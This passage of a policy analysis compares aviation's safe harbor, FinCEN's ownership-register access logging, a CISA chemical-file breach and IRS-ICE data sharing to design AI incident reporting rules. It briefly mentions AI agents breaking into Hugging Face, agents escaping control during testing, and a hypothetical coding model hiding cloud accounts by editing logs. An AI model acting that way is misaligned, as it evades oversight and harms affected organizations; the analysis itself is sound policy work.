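| Honest mistake, reported on day 7 | No | No, but it may record a violation |
| Honest mistake, reported on day 14 | No | Yes, using the radar data |
| Deliberate violation, reported on day 7 | No | Yes, using the radar data |
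| Honest mistake, but the FAA found another violation in the past five years | No | Yes, using the radar data |
| The flight ended in an accident | Yes | Yes |

A pilot also loses the waiver if the event shows that she isn't competent to fly. NASA sends reports of accidents and crimes to the authorities with the names still attached.

TinyFish's *flight recorders without immunity* calls the penalty waiver statutory, but the waiver rests on FAA policy. The FAA has still kept some form of it for about 50 years, which may matter as much to pilots as its legal status.

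### Does protection produce more reports?

The system received a few hundred reports a month in its early years and roughly 100,000 a year by the late 2010s, for a total of about two million. This shows that people will report their mistakes in large numbers, but it isn't good evidence that legal protection causes them to. The basic terms have changed little since 1979, so they can't explain most of the growth, while air traffic grew, filing became easier, and airlines began forwarding reports from their own safety programs.

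In 2001 Denmark made reports from aviation professionals confidential and shielded the people who filed them from punishment. Its air traffic control provider received about 15 reports in the year before the change and more than 900 in the year after. But the same law made reporting compulsory and punished those who failed to report. The combination probably works, though these figures can't isolate the effect of the shield.

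Collecting more reports also doesn't show how common a problem is. A pilot who suspects that radar caught her mistake has an extra reason to file, so the database overrepresents some mistakes. The database is much better for discovering that a type of mistake exists than for measuring how often it happens.

### GovAI's proposals for AI incidents

*Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 policy brief by Zaheed Kara for the AI policy research organization GovAI, proposes a trial of safe harbors alongside tougher reporting duties. Kara's premise is that the public learned of recent incidents from researchers, government evaluators, the companies that AI agents broke into and developers' own disclosures, although several jurisdictions already had reporting laws. OpenAI did notify EU authorities about the Hugging Face attack, but EU rules don't require an outside investigation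 or routine sharing of lessons among developers.

The brief would extend mandatory reporting to near misses and to incidents during training, evaluation and internal use. It would also require independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses. *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, favors voluntary channels for near misses. Aviation's main channel for near misses is voluntary, which supports this position. But thousands of pilots fly similar routes, so one pilot's silence rarely hides a danger for long. With only a handful of companies running frontier models, one company's silence could leave everyone else unaware of a danger.

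Kara also wants reliable ways to trace an AI agent to the company running it. According to *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026), Hugging Face disclosed the attack on July 16, and OpenAI revealed on July 21 that its agents were responsible. A reporting deadline doesn't help during such a gap if the developer doesn't yet know that the agents are its own.

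The brief recommends that rules specify which data developers must keep. One industry proposal, SAFE, lists nine categories of evidence that such rules could cover, including the prompts given to an agent, the tools it used, its permissions and the points at which a human approved its actions. SAFE would have a company notify the affected organization immediately, file a confidential report within four business days and publish preliminary findings within 30 days. But as TinyFish notes, SAFE offers no legal safe harbor, so a company that complied would be producing evidence that its opponents could use against it.

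The remaining recommendations are that developers plan how to fix failures, that someone check that they do, and that the whole industry learn from the results.

### How a safe harbor for AI reports could work

An AI safe harbor could combine CIRCIA's limit on use with aviation's waiver of penalties. In the earlier example of the coding model that hid its cloud accounts by editing activity logs, the company might have promised weekly log reviews in its published safety framework and then skipped them for a month.

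1. The engineer finds the altered logs on March 2. By March 5 the company files a full account, including the skipped reviews, with an office that has no power to penalize it.
2. The office alerts any agency that needs to act on an immediate danger, and sends other developers a version without the company's name.
3. The attorney general may not use the report, or anything derived from it, against the company.
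4. If she learns of the skipped reviews from an employee, she may investigate and record a violation. She may not seek the usual penalty of up to $1 million, provided the failure was not deliberate and the company restores the reviews by an agreed date.
5. The company loses the waiver if it left out important facts, destroyed the logs or had a similar violation recently. It also loses it if someone was seriously hurt.

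Such a scheme would need a statute, and choosing an office to run it is difficult. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* draws on nine reporting systems in safety-critical industries and discusses how those run by regulators differ from those run by other agencies. In the United States, NIST would be an obvious candidate because it isn't a regulator. But it belongs to the Commerce Department, which also enforces export controls, so it would be less separate from the enforcer than NASA is from the FAA.

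Kolt and colleagues also describe an incentive that doesn't excuse anyone from liability. Developers joining a voluntary scheme would pay a deposit and get it back in stages if they took part in good faith. A company that deposited $10 million, for example, might recover $2 million a year for five years. The refunds would reward regular participation, but they probably wouldn't persuade a company to disclose an incident that could cost it $100 million in court.

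### The case against

The most serious objection to a safe harbor is that it can protect negligence. A company could run its agents carelessly, report each escape promptly and never be penalized. Pilots have a strong personal reason to be careful whatever the FAA does, because they are on the plane. When an AI agent breaks into another company's systems, the damage falls on someone else, so removing penalties takes away more of the reason to be careful.

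The FAA excludes deliberate and repeated violations from its waiver, but its five-year rule would fit companies badly. California alleges that OpenAI lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. Under a rule like the FAA's, a recorded violation after the first event could cost the company its waiver for the next five years, when officials most want the later reports. An AI safe harbor would need a different test for repetition, such as whether the company had already promised to fix the same failure.

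Even OpenAI supports liability for severe harms, with "no blanket safe harbor", in its June 2026 blueprint for federal legislation, which Khan analyzes. Khan adds that turning this into a workable standard would be difficult. Aviation similarly leaves room for liability after accidents, which the National Transportation Safety Board investigates. People who sue after a crash can use the facts its investigators gather, but federal law bars the Board's conclusions about the cause from their cases.

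Limits on use may also hurt victims, since a report may contain the clearest explanation of how they were harmed. The usual defense of safe harbors, that they protect the report and not the underlying facts, is true of CIRCIA, but it helps victims only if those facts exist somewhere else. A company could tell its engineers to write their analysis solely for the report, which would keep plaintiffs from obtaining it. Kara's recommendation on preserving data would help. If the law requires the company to keep the agent's prompts, actions and permissions, a victim can reconstruct much of the event without the report.

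The reply that officials can still use facts they find by other means is also weaker for AI than for aviation, where the FAA has radar. In the Hugging Face case, the victim could trace the intrusion in its own systems. But when a model edits logs inside its developer's offices, the only evidence may be the developer's records and its employees' memories, so an official who can't act on the report may have no independent way to discover the event.

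If the attorney general hears of the March report and then subpoenas the raw logs, CIRCIA's word "solely" lets her argue that she got the information from the subpoena. Aviation's ban on using information derived from a report gives the company a stronger argument that the case began with its report. In *Kastigar v. United States* (1972), a case about compelled testimony, the Supreme Court required prosecutors to prove that their evidence came from a wholly independent source. An AI law could adopt the same test, but the attorney general would then need records showing when and how she learned each fact. Independent investigations, as Kara proposes, would produce evidence separate from the report, and lawmakers would have to decide whether the attorney general could use it.

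Confidential reports can also hide patterns from the public. NASA avoids this by publishing accounts without names, but readers would have recognized OpenAI in any useful account of the Hugging Face attack. A law could waive penalties without keeping reports secret. It could require the government to publish them under the company's name after a delay, once the company has repaired any security flaws, and still bar regulators from using them against the company. Companies would fear the publicity, and victims could use the published account to decide whether to sue.

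Near misses are therefore the best place to try a safe harbor. The state laws mostly don't require developers to report them, so attorneys general would lose little evidence that they now receive, and there are fewer injured people whose claims a safe harbor could obstruct. To judge the trial, officials could check how many of the incidents that outsiders uncovered had already been reported by the developers. Counting reports wouldn't show whether the trial had worked, because an increase could mean either more candor or more incidents. If the share already reported rose from three in ten to seven in ten, that would suggest that developers had become more candid. With numbers that small, the trial would have to run for several years.

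## The US company-ownership register: access that is logged and audited

A limit on use is hard to enforce if nobody knows who opened a report or why. Some of the most detailed American rules for tracking this cover a register of company owners, which Congress created in January 2021 with the Corporate Transparency Act. The Act required most companies to name their beneficial owners, meaning the people who control them or own at least 25% of them. Each report gives an owner's name, date of birth and address, and the number and an image of a passport or similar document.

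The reports go to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), a bureau of the Treasury Department. Congress wanted to stop criminals from hiding behind shell companies, which exist on paper and often have no visible owner. According to CBS News' *Musk said he'd "look into" a corporate disclosure law*, the reporting requirement took effect in 2024 and covered nearly 33 million companies. US companies had filed about 15 million reports by the time the government exempted them in 2025.

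The statute, 31 U.S.C. 5336(c), makes the reports confidential and lists who may receive them. The details are in a December 2023 rule, FinCEN's *Beneficial Ownership Information Access and Safeguards* (2023). Its current text, in eCFR's *Availability of beneficial ownership information reported under this part*, forbids federal, state, local and tribal officials from disclosing the reported information. The duty of confidentiality therefore still applies when a report passes from one government to another, whereas New York's exemption for AI incident reports binds only New York agencies.

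### Who may ask, and what they must show

| Recipient | What it must show | What it may use the information for |
|---|---|---|
| Federal agency engaged in national security, intelligence or law enforcement | Specific reasons, in writing, why the information is relevant | The activity it named |
| State, local or tribal law enforcement | That a court has authorized it to seek the information, and that the information is relevant | The criminal or civil investigation |
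| Foreign police, prosecutors, judges or security agencies | A request through a US federal agency, under a treaty or from a country the US trusts | The investigation, prosecution or security activity |
| Bank or other financial institution | The company's consent | Legally required checks on its customers |
| Regulator of such an institution | Legal authority to supervise those checks, and an agreement with FinCEN | Supervising those checks |
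| Treasury staff | Official duties that require access | Those duties, including tax administration |

The public cannot see the register. Local police and prosecutors need authorization from any court with jurisdiction over the investigation, but the rule doesn't require a warrant. Federal agencies, including those that enforce export controls, need only FinCEN's approval.

The last row of the table shows the weakness. Other agencies must sign an agreement, log their requests and submit to audits, but Treasury's own staff, including those at the Internal Revenue Service, follow whatever procedures the Secretary sets. If the Commerce Department ran an AI registry with the same exception, its export-control staff would also be covered by internal procedures instead of those duties.

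### What an agency must do to get access

The rule puts an agency through the following steps, which resemble the older safeguards for tax records:

1. The agency signs an agreement with FinCEN. It describes the information that staff will see, the limits on electronic access, the conditions for passing information on, and the arrangements for security and inspection.
2. The agency writes procedures and trains its staff. Its head must personally approve the procedures and certify to FinCEN that they comply with the rule.
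3. It sets up a secure storage system that satisfies the Treasury Secretary.
4. For each request, it asks for as little information as practicable and certifies its reasons.
5. It permanently records the date of each request, who made it, the reason and any disclosure of the information. The record must also contain enough to reconstruct the reason later.
6. It limits access to authorized staff who work directly on the matter and need the information for their duties. They must verify their identity, and must have had the training or received the information from a trained colleague.
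7. The agency audits its own use every year and sends FinCEN an annual report on its procedures. Its head certifies compliance every six months, and FinCEN carries out its own annual audit of the agencies.

The fifth step matters most. An entry that gives only "fraud investigation" as the reason wouldn't meet the rule, because an auditor couldn't reconstruct the case from it. California's AI law, by contrast, doesn't require officials to record why they opened or forwarded a filing.

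FinCEN can, at its sole discretion, suspend or permanently bar one official's or a whole agency's access to the register. Criminal penalties go up to a $250,000 fine and five years in prison, or $500,000 and ten years in more serious cases, according to the summary in PolicyRisk's *Title 31, §5336*. Civil penalties can reach $500 a day.

The offense is also broader than the one in the Trade Secrets Act, because it covers knowing use as well as disclosure. Under the rule, use includes unauthorized access and any breach of the security requirements in connection with access. An official who looks up a neighbor's company out of curiosity can therefore be prosecuted even if they tell nobody.

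The rule has a few gaps. It requires a record of each request to FinCEN, but doesn't expressly require one each time somebody opens the copy an agency keeps in its own system. The yearly audit has to check who "accessed and used" the information, which would be difficult without such records, so FinCEN should require them in its agreements with agencies. FinCEN also doesn't have to tell a company that an agency has looked at its report, and nobody has to publish the audits.

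The statute requires FinCEN to keep a company's information for at least five years after the company terminates. The agencies' request logs are permanent. Neither the statute nor the rule sets a maximum period for keeping company information, and the rule sets no deadline for agencies to delete what they receive.

### One request from an export-control office

Suppose Congress copied these rules for an AI registry at the Department of Energy. A developer has reported the locations of its clusters, its chip counts, its average utilization and the dates of its training runs. One cluster is in a country to which exports of advanced chips need a US license.

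The Bureau of Industry and Security, which enforces export controls, has license records for 42,000 chips at that site. It also has an invoice suggesting that a reseller delivered thousands more without a license. The Bureau already has trained analysts, a secure system and an agreement with the registry, so an analyst can submit a request on June 3. The request has to be narrow, so the analyst asks only for the number and type of chips at that site on May 1 and leaves out utilization and training dates, which have no bearing on the reseller. The head of the Bureau, or someone she designates, certifies that this is a law-enforcement matter and explains what the invoice shows.

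The registry can refuse if the Bureau has missed a requirement, if the purpose is unlawful or for "other good cause". Here it approves the request and replies that the site had 50,000 chips. By the end of the summer, the Bureau's log entry reads as follows:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Date | June 3 |
| Requester | The analyst's name |
| Reason | Suspected unlicensed delivery by a reseller, with the case number and a reference to the invoice |
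| Information received | Chip count and type, one site, May 1 |
| Passed on to | Justice Department, July 20, as a referral for prosecution |

The analyst may compare the 50,000 with the license records and discuss the gap of 8,000 with authorized colleagues on the same case. The Bureau may refer the case to the Justice Department and use the figure in court, where the other side would see it. It could also penalize the developer if the developer was involved. CIRCIA's limits on use would have prevented that penalty, but FinCEN's rule doesn't protect the company that filed.

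The Bureau may not send the figure to a state tax office or use it to review the developer's license application for a different site, unless the registry authorizes the further sharing or grants a new request. A request to use it for the license review might well succeed, since reviewing licenses for advanced chips probably counts as a national security activity. So the purpose limit mainly makes officials explain and record each new use. It also blocks uses that fit none of the permitted categories, but those categories are wide.

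An auditor would later check the log against the case file:

- Did the Bureau open the case before June 3, or did someone create it afterwards to justify the search?
- Does the invoice support the stated reason?
- Could the Bureau have asked for less?
- Was everyone who opened the figure trained and working on the case?

Suppose the storage system shows that another employee opened the figure on September 9, the day she was reviewing the developer's other license application. The auditor would ask her why, and the registry could suspend her access or the whole Bureau's. But if the original analyst had remembered the number and mentioned it to her, the auditor would find nothing. The registry could reduce that risk by disclosing less, for example by saying only whether the site had more than 42,000 chips.

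### Objections from police, banks and business owners

In 2023, 42 state attorneys general wrote to FinCEN that the safeguards in its draft rule were too strict, according to the California Department of Justice's *State and Local Entities Must Have Access to Corporate Ownership Information*. The Act required local agencies only to get a court's authorization, but the draft would also have required them to justify each request to FinCEN in writing. The attorneys general argued that this would let FinCEN second-guess the judge. The final rule eased this requirement. A local agency must certify that the information is relevant and describe what the court allowed it to seek, but only federal agencies have to give specific reasons.

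The fixed administrative work remained, and it is the greatest burden for agencies that rarely use the register. If the training, certifications and audits take 300 hours of staff time a year, that averages half an hour per request for an agency that makes 600 requests. For a small police department that makes three, it averages 100 hours per request, and the department might decide not to use the register.

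The 2022 draft rule would have let banks consult the register only to comply with FinCEN's own requirement to identify customers' owners. The American Bankers Association objected that this would make the register practically useless to banks. The final rule lets banks use the information to meet any legal requirement meant to counter money laundering or terrorist financing, or to protect national security, if they reasonably need it for that. They still need each company's consent, and they can't use the information for unrelated business such as marketing, or make it available to anyone physically in China or Russia.

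Business owners objected to handing over the information at all. In December 2024 a federal district court blocked the Act nationwide, an appeals court revived it on December 23, and another panel of the same court blocked it again on December 26, according to Land Line's *BOI reporting* (2026). It came back into force in February 2025. By then many owners had stopped keeping track of what they had to file and when.

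The constitutional challenges have mostly failed. In December 2025 the federal appeals court for the Eleventh Circuit held that the Act regulates commerce and, "as a uniform and limited reporting requirement", does not on its face violate the Fourth Amendment's ban on unreasonable searches (Mondaq, *Eleventh Circuit Upholds Constitutionality Of Corporate Transparency Act*). On October 5, 2026, the Supreme Court declined to hear two challenges to the Act (Pinner 2026, *Justices Won't Hear Corporate Transparency Act Challenges*).

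An AI registry that collects only names and a compute total is close to the ownership register in being "uniform and limited". A court might be more skeptical of one that also collects security plans and test results. The Eleventh Circuit rejected a challenge to the ownership law as written, so a company could still contest a particular search later.

### The 2025 exemption and the data already filed

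In March 2025 the Treasury announced that it would stop enforcing the Act against US citizens and domestic companies, and then exempted them in an interim rule. It made the exemption permanent in August 2026. The states challenging the rule say the number of companies required to report fell from more than 32 million to under 30,000, according to Land Line. Only foreign companies registered to do business in the United States must still file, and they don't have to name American owners. The states also argue that a foreign company can avoid reporting by setting up an American subsidiary.

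The Treasury justified the exemption mainly by the cost to small businesses, which it put at billions of dollars a year, and by arguing that indiscriminate collection would not give police highly valuable information. The government also cited privacy and information security as reasons for deleting the old reports, although an unusually strict access rule already protected those reports. The strict rule evidently didn't settle whether the government should hold the information at all.

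In September 2025, FinCEN promised to destroy the reports that exempt owners had filed. The small-business lobby NFIB welcomed the promise in *Major Win for Main Street* (2025), and FinCEN confirmed the plan in August 2026. According to the U.S. Treasury's *FinCEN Permanently Ends Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements*, FinCEN will delete information about anyone it reasonably believes to be a US person, for example because the report lists a US passport or driver's license. Mondaq's *FinCEN Narrows Beneficial Ownership Information Reporting Requirements* (2026) adds that FinCEN will also delete information about exempt domestic companies. FinCEN won't confirm individual deletions, but will post a notice when it has finished.

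FinCEN plans to delete information about US persons from the database only once. According to KPMG's *CTA Beneficial Ownership Information (BOI) Reporting*, any such information in filings made after February 10, 2027, will stay there even if a company included it by mistake.

Two lawsuits seek to stop the deletion. On October 27, 20 states and the District of Columbia sued, arguing that the exemptions exceed the Treasury's authority. They also say that FinCEN announced the deletion without public comment and that deleting the records conflicts with federal record-retention requirements, according to National Law Review's *States Challenge FinCEN’s Corporate Transparency Act Exemptions* (2026). In November, two county prosecutors, from Minnesota and Arizona, filed the other suit, CBS News reported. They argue that without the register, investigators have to subpoena one bank after another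 to find out who owns a shell company.

When Sidley's *State Attorneys General Sue to Challenge FinCEN’s Beneficial Ownership Reporting Rule* (2026) appeared, it was unclear whether the deletion had begun. If it has, a ruling for the states might come too late to recover the reports.

The five-year minimum seems to favor the states, because most of the companies still exist and their five years haven't started. The Treasury could answer that the minimum covers only a "reporting company" and that an exempt company is no longer one. The states would reply that it was one when it filed. The blog post *Shall Be Maintained* argues separately that the deletion plan appears only in the rule's preamble, so there is no regulatory text to test against the statute. It also argues that FinCEN's reasons provide no legal authority for the deletion.

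The government acknowledged in its Supreme Court brief that a future administration could rescind the exemption, according to National Law Review's *Corporate Transparency Act Update* (2026). Owners might then have to refile the information that FinCEN had deleted.

FinCEN's rules did not make clear to company owners or investigators how long ownership reports would be kept once the reporting duty ended. Exempt owners have waited well over a year for the deletion of reports they no longer have to file, and prosecutors may lose those reports all at once. This is a reason for an AI registry's retention rules to cover what happens to filings when the reporting duty ends. A law could require the agency to keep each filing for a fixed number of years, even if a later rule exempts the developer, and then delete it. Developers would then know how long the government would hold their compute figures,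 and investigators would know how long they had to request them.

### Where the comparison with AI fails

The ownership register covered tens of millions of companies, while an AI registry would probably cover a few dozen at most. The prosecutors argue for collecting ownership reports in advance mainly because nobody can tell which companies will turn out to be suspicious. With frontier AI, officials usually know which company to ask, so the case for a large standing file is weaker. Collecting in advance still has some value, because a company might alter or delete its records once it knows that officials are interested.

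If agencies made only 40 requests a year to an AI registry, an auditor could read every one instead of sampling them, and an independent reviewer could approve each one before the registry answered it. For the company-ownership register, Congress required only local agencies to get approval in advance, from a court, but an AI law could require prior approval for federal agencies too.

The access log itself would be sensitive. If the registry published the number of requests for each developer, investors and rivals who saw three requests about one company in a month would conclude that it was probably under investigation. The registry could safely publish totals by purpose, such as the number of requests for export enforcement, as long as the totals were large enough that readers couldn't guess the company.

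AI filings also contain secrets that a rival could use immediately. An owner's passport number is dangerous in a leaked database, but an official who glances at it will soon forget it. She will remember that a developer has 50,000 chips and uses 40% of their capacity, and she may later work for a competitor. Logging protects this kind of information less well, so the registry would need to rely more on giving narrow answers and on leaving the detailed records with the developer.

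A company can report its owners without admitting fault, and the law can punish a false answer. But logging everyone who reads an incident report does little to reassure the engineers who write it if a reader may use it to seek a penalty. AI incident reports would therefore need CIRCIA's limits on use as well as FinCEN's access logs.

The last difference is that most agencies would rarely need an AI filing, and some would need one only in an emergency. Under FinCEN's procedure, a public-health agency that had never signed an agreement couldn't receive a report about a model that had helped someone make a pathogen. A registry could sign agreements in advance with the few agencies most likely to need its files. For other agencies, the law could let the registry release what the emergency requires, record the reason the same day and have an auditor review the decision within a month.

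## Two failures: breached chemical-security files and reused tax records

The ownership register's access rules are only about three years old, so there is little evidence of how well they work under pressure. Two older regimes show how such rules can fail. One collected security plans from chemical plants. Six months after the program's legal authority expired, an intruder reached the system that held the plans. The other protects tax records, from which immigration officials requested 1.28 million people's addresses in 2025.

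### What the chemical program held

The Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards were meant to keep terrorists from stealing dangerous chemicals or blowing them up on site. Plants that held more than set amounts of certain chemicals filed reports through CISA's online Chemical Security Assessment Tool. CISA's *Chemical Security Assessment Tool (CSAT) Ivanti Notification* describes four kinds of file, and an AI registry could easily end up holding something similar to each.

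| File | What it contained | Nearest AI equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| Top-Screen survey | The plant's name and address, and the amount, concentration and storage of its chemicals | A cluster's location and chip count |
| Security vulnerability assessment | The plant's weak points and where its security features were | An assessment of how someone could steal model weights |
| Site security plan | Fences, locks, alarms and cybersecurity controls, and how the plant had dealt with its weak points | The measures that protect the weights |
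| Personnel records | Names, birth dates and sometimes passport numbers of people seeking access to restricted areas, for checks against terrorist ties | Staff with access to the weights |

Only plants that CISA considered high-risk had to file the assessments and plans. Federal law gave these files their own category, Chemical-terrorism Vulnerability Information. Readers needed special training and a task that required the file. FOIA did not apply, and in enforcement proceedings the government had to treat the files as if they were classified. These rules protected the files better than any state AI law protects filings.

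Congress let the program's authority lapse in July 2023, so CISA could no longer require plants to file anything or carry out their security plans.

### The intrusion

Between January 23 and 26, 2024, an intruder got into an Ivanti remote-access device that served the filing system. The intruder installed a webshell, a hidden program that lets an outsider run commands on a machine, and used it several times over two days. CISA noticed on January 26, took the system offline and brought in investigators from three teams in CISA and its parent department, Homeland Security.

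Investigators found no sign that the intruder had gone beyond the device or taken any data. CISA had encrypted the files, and the intruder's type of access did not extend to the keys, so theft seems unlikely. But CISA could not rule out that the intruder had seen the files, and it told participants that all four kinds, along with user accounts, might have been exposed. The number of people and organizations potentially at risk made the breach a "major incident" under the federal information-security law, even without evidence of theft.

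CISA's (2024) letter to the plants is dated June 20, 146 days after the agency discovered the intrusion. Officials had acknowledged the breach to reporters since March, according to TechTarget's *CISA discloses breach of Chemical Security Assessment Tool*. A plant that learned in June that its alarm layout might have leaked had gone nearly five months without a reason to change it. The 72-hour deadline in CISA's own incident rule would not have helped, because it applies to notifying the government, not the people affected. California's and New York's AI laws set no deadline for telling a developer that someone has broken into its filings.

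CISA could not write to the workers whose personnel details it had exposed, because the program had not authorized it to collect their contact information. It asked the plants to notify the workers or send it their addresses. Collecting less data is usually good for security, but here it kept the agency from warning people directly.

### Files that outlived their program

Homeland Security judged that, in the worst case, the only people the breach might harm were those whose employers had submitted their details for vetting between December 2015 and July 2023. CISA offered them 18 months of identity protection. But the vetting had ended with the program, and if CISA had deleted the records then, the intruder could not have put anyone in that group at risk.

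The security plans were still useful to an attacker after the statute lapsed and CISA lost the power to enforce them, because a plant's fences and locks stay where they are.

In its account, CISA does not mention the lapse, explain why the files were still on a connected system, or state whether it has kept them since. It could reasonably have kept them for a while. Congress might have revived the program, and plants would then have had to file everything again if the files had been destroyed. The National Archives would probably also have had to approve any destruction. But neither reason required the files to stay reachable through a remote-access device. CISA could have moved them to offline storage in August 2023, which would have kept them out of the intruder's reach.

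The lapse also cast doubt on the files' special protection, because the statute that lapsed had created both that protection and the duty to file. It is unclear whether CISA could still have penalized someone who mishandled a file in 2024.

AI filings could end up in the same position. If Congress overrode the state AI laws, as one draft bill would have done for three years, the offices in Sacramento and Albany would stop receiving reports but still have the old ones. Neither law has rules for what the offices should do with them in that case.

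### How section 6103 protects tax records

Section 6103 of the Internal Revenue Code is the main federal law on the confidentiality of tax records. Congress wrote its present form in 1976, after Watergate and the White House's efforts to harass people on its "enemies list", as Judge Edwards recounts in *Centro de Trabajadores Unidos v. Bessent* (2026). The law makes tax returns and "return information" confidential by default. "Return information" covers nearly everything the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) holds about a person, including name and address. Officials may disclose these records only under exceptions listed in the Code, each with its own conditions.

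Two exceptions matter most for non-tax crimes. Federal prosecutors with a court order can get almost any tax information, including what the taxpayer filed. The head of an agency and a few other senior officials can get information without a court order if it did not come from the taxpayer, such as a bank's report of interest it paid.

That second route, section 6103(i)(2), requires a written request with the taxpayer's name and address, the tax periods, the criminal statute and the specific reason the information is relevant. The IRS may give the information only to officers "personally and directly engaged" in the case, who may use it "solely" for that case. None of the AI laws has a purpose limit this tight.

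An agency that receives tax information has duties much like those in FinCEN's rules. It must keep a permanent record of each request, limit access to the information and report on its safeguards. When it has finished with the information, it must return it, make it unreadable or continue to protect it.

The IRS inspects these agencies and can refuse to send more tax records to one that falls short. Willful disclosure of tax information is a felony. A taxpayer can also sue the government over a knowing or negligent disclosure, for at least $1,000 each time, unless the official made a good-faith mistake about what section 6103 means.

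### 1.28 million requests

In March 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to remove barriers to sharing data with one another. On April 7 the Treasury signed an agreement with the Department of Homeland Security, which includes Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE). Under it, the IRS would supply the last known addresses of people under criminal investigation, mainly for failing to leave the country after a final order of removal. According to news reports, IRS officials worried about whether this was legal.

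On paper, the agreement followed the statute closely. ICE promised to give each person's name and address, the tax period, the criminal statute, the date of the removal order, the reason, and the names of the officers working on the case.

On June 27 ICE sent the IRS a list of about 1.28 million people. The IRS wrote a program to compare the list with its own records, and on August 7 it supplied 47,289 addresses, 3.7% of what ICE had asked for. According to *The IRS Provided Addresses for Nearly 47,000 Persons* (2026), a report by the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA), the program checked only that the address field contained a five- or nine-digit number that might be a ZIP code. Entries stating that the person had refused to give an address passed if a made-up ZIP code such as 11111 followed.

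The program could also be too strict. When ICE had no taxpayer number, the program could reject a true match because one record had "AVE" and the other had "AVE." with a period.

For people with a taxpayer number, the program matched the name and number without comparing addresses. The IRS supplied 42,695 of the addresses this way, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Updates on Litigation over the IRS-ICE Information-Sharing Agreement* (2026). One ICE employee received the whole batch.

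TIGTA raised the bad addresses with the IRS in November and December 2025. The IRS checked by hand and told Homeland Security about the problem on January 23, 2026. On February 11 the IRS admitted in court that it might have supplied addresses in response to incomplete requests. It estimated that this happened in under 5% of cases, or for fewer than about 2,400 people.

The judge hearing one of the lawsuits found that the IRS had broken the law about 42,695 times, far more than the IRS's own count (Fortune, 2026). The IRS counted only requests in which the address turned out to be bad, while she counted every request for which it had not checked the address. The statute requires the IRS to check before it discloses, so her count seems the better one.

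### The legal arguments

The government's main argument is a good one and rests on the statute's definitions. Under Section 6103(i)(2), "taxpayer return information" cannot be obtained without a court order, but for this purpose a taxpayer's identity, which includes a mailing address, does not count as such information. The IRS therefore has to hand over an address when it gets a valid request.

Opponents replied that Congress meant agencies to get addresses only along with other information. A 1982 congressional report supports this reading, and the IRS's manual had called address-only requests invalid. Opponents also pointed out that the exception for finding fugitives requires a court order, so reading the other exception broadly would let ICE avoid that requirement.

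The plaintiffs' larger objection was that ICE probably did not have particular officers working on each of 1.28 million investigations. At one hour each, the investigations would occupy 640 people for a year. The government answered that an officer could be "personally and directly" engaged in an investigation that begins with a high-level view of the data.

| Date | Court | Ruling |
|---|---|---|
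| May 12, 2025 | District court, Washington, D.C. | Refused to block the agreement |
| November 21, 2025 | Another judge of the same court | Barred the IRS from sharing more except in strict compliance with section 6103 |
| February 5, 2026 | District court, Massachusetts | Barred ICE and Homeland Security from using the data they already had |
| February 24, 2026 | Appeals court, D.C. Circuit | Upheld the refusal of May 2025 |
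| September 8, 2026 | Appeals court, D.C. Circuit | Upheld the bar of November 2025 |

The two appeals rulings are compatible. In February the court considered only the agreement's text and found that the law allowed the IRS to supply addresses alone. Edwards called the wording "crystal clear" and gave the old IRS manual little weight because it does not bind anyone. In September a panel considered what the IRS had done and found that its matching procedure probably broke the law, because it did not require ICE to supply an address and did not limit who received the results. The court wrote that the government "has no legitimate interest in conducting criminal investigations in violation of the statute", according to FedScoop's *Appeals court keeps block on IRS from sharing taxpayer data with ICE*.

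Bloomberg Government's *IRS-DHS Data Sharing Execution Questioned by Appeals Court* reports that a Justice Department lawyer had called the disclosures an error rather than the policy. The IRS had designed the procedure and run it on the whole list, which weakens that defense.

The Massachusetts ruling is under appeal. At a hearing on October 7, judges repeatedly suggested that the government's reading of the law could expose nearly anyone's tax returns (Manganis 2026, *1st Circ. Skeptical Of Legal Basis For IRS-ICE Data Sharing*). The court appears not to have ruled by early December.

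The purpose limit partly held. The courts enforced its conditions, but they also let the executive use an exception in a way the IRS had rejected for years, without any change in the law. Moran's AI incident bill has a much vaguer exception than the tax law's, for preventing risks to national security or public safety. If an office promised in guidance to read that exception narrowly, the executive could later drop that reading, as it did with the one in the IRS manual.

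### Which safeguards worked, and when

The earliest warning came from the IRS's November 2023 review of ICE's security, which found weaknesses. The IRS had done the review because ICE was already getting some tax information through the Justice Department. ICE then missed three half-yearly deadlines to explain how it would fix the weaknesses. In July 2025 it sent a plan with no completion dates. ICE also stated in the plan that it advised staff not to receive tax information directly. The IRS still sent the addresses the next month.

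The IRS could have refused to share the records until ICE fixed the problems, but that decision rested with an administration that wanted them shared. A rule that automatically suspended an agency after a missed deadline would have stopped this transfer without requiring any official to refuse. ICE missed another deadline in January 2026, and a partial government shutdown prevented a site visit due that April.

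TIGTA's inspectors did well in the circumstances. They found the matching errors within months, and the IRS confirmed the errors. But the inspectors started after the two departments had signed the agreement, and they did not examine whether it was legal.

The courts stopped further sharing 106 days after the transfer and stopped ICE from using the data 182 days after it. The second order, in February, couldn't undo agents' earlier access to any addresses they had already read. The more promising part of the November order may be its requirement that the IRS notify the court before disclosing anything more. The IRS can file the notice under seal, so suspects don't learn about an investigation. A similar requirement to notify a judge would suit an AI registry.

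Record-keeping helped mostly in reconstructing what had happened. The IRS could state exactly how many addresses it had sent and how it had matched them, and the judge based the finding on that. Logs have been less reliable for catching individual IRS employees who snoop. PJ Media's *IRS Couldn't Detect Suspicious Searches of Politicians, CEOs, and Celebrities* (2026), an opinion site's summary of another TIGTA audit, reports that 86 of nearly six million searches, made by 52 employees, were suspicious and are now under investigation. Certain searches by partial surname bypassed the monitoring.

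Charles Littlejohn, a contractor who stole thousands of tax returns, including President Trump's, used broad search terms to hide whom he was looking for. In an AI registry with 20 developers, an official could hide which one they were looking for by requesting the whole list. The request would look routine in the log, so an auditor would have to ask why the official needed all 20.

As of July 2026, 16 of the 413 IRS systems with personal or tax data did not send their logs to the agency's central monitoring tool, down from 53 of 389 a year earlier, according to ExecutiveGov's *TIGTA Rates IRS Cybersecurity Not Effective for FY 2026*. PJ Media reports that the IRS had failed to notify 276 taxpayers in 122 closed cases of unauthorized access, and that some later waited nearly four years for a notice.

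### Who could sue over a company's filing

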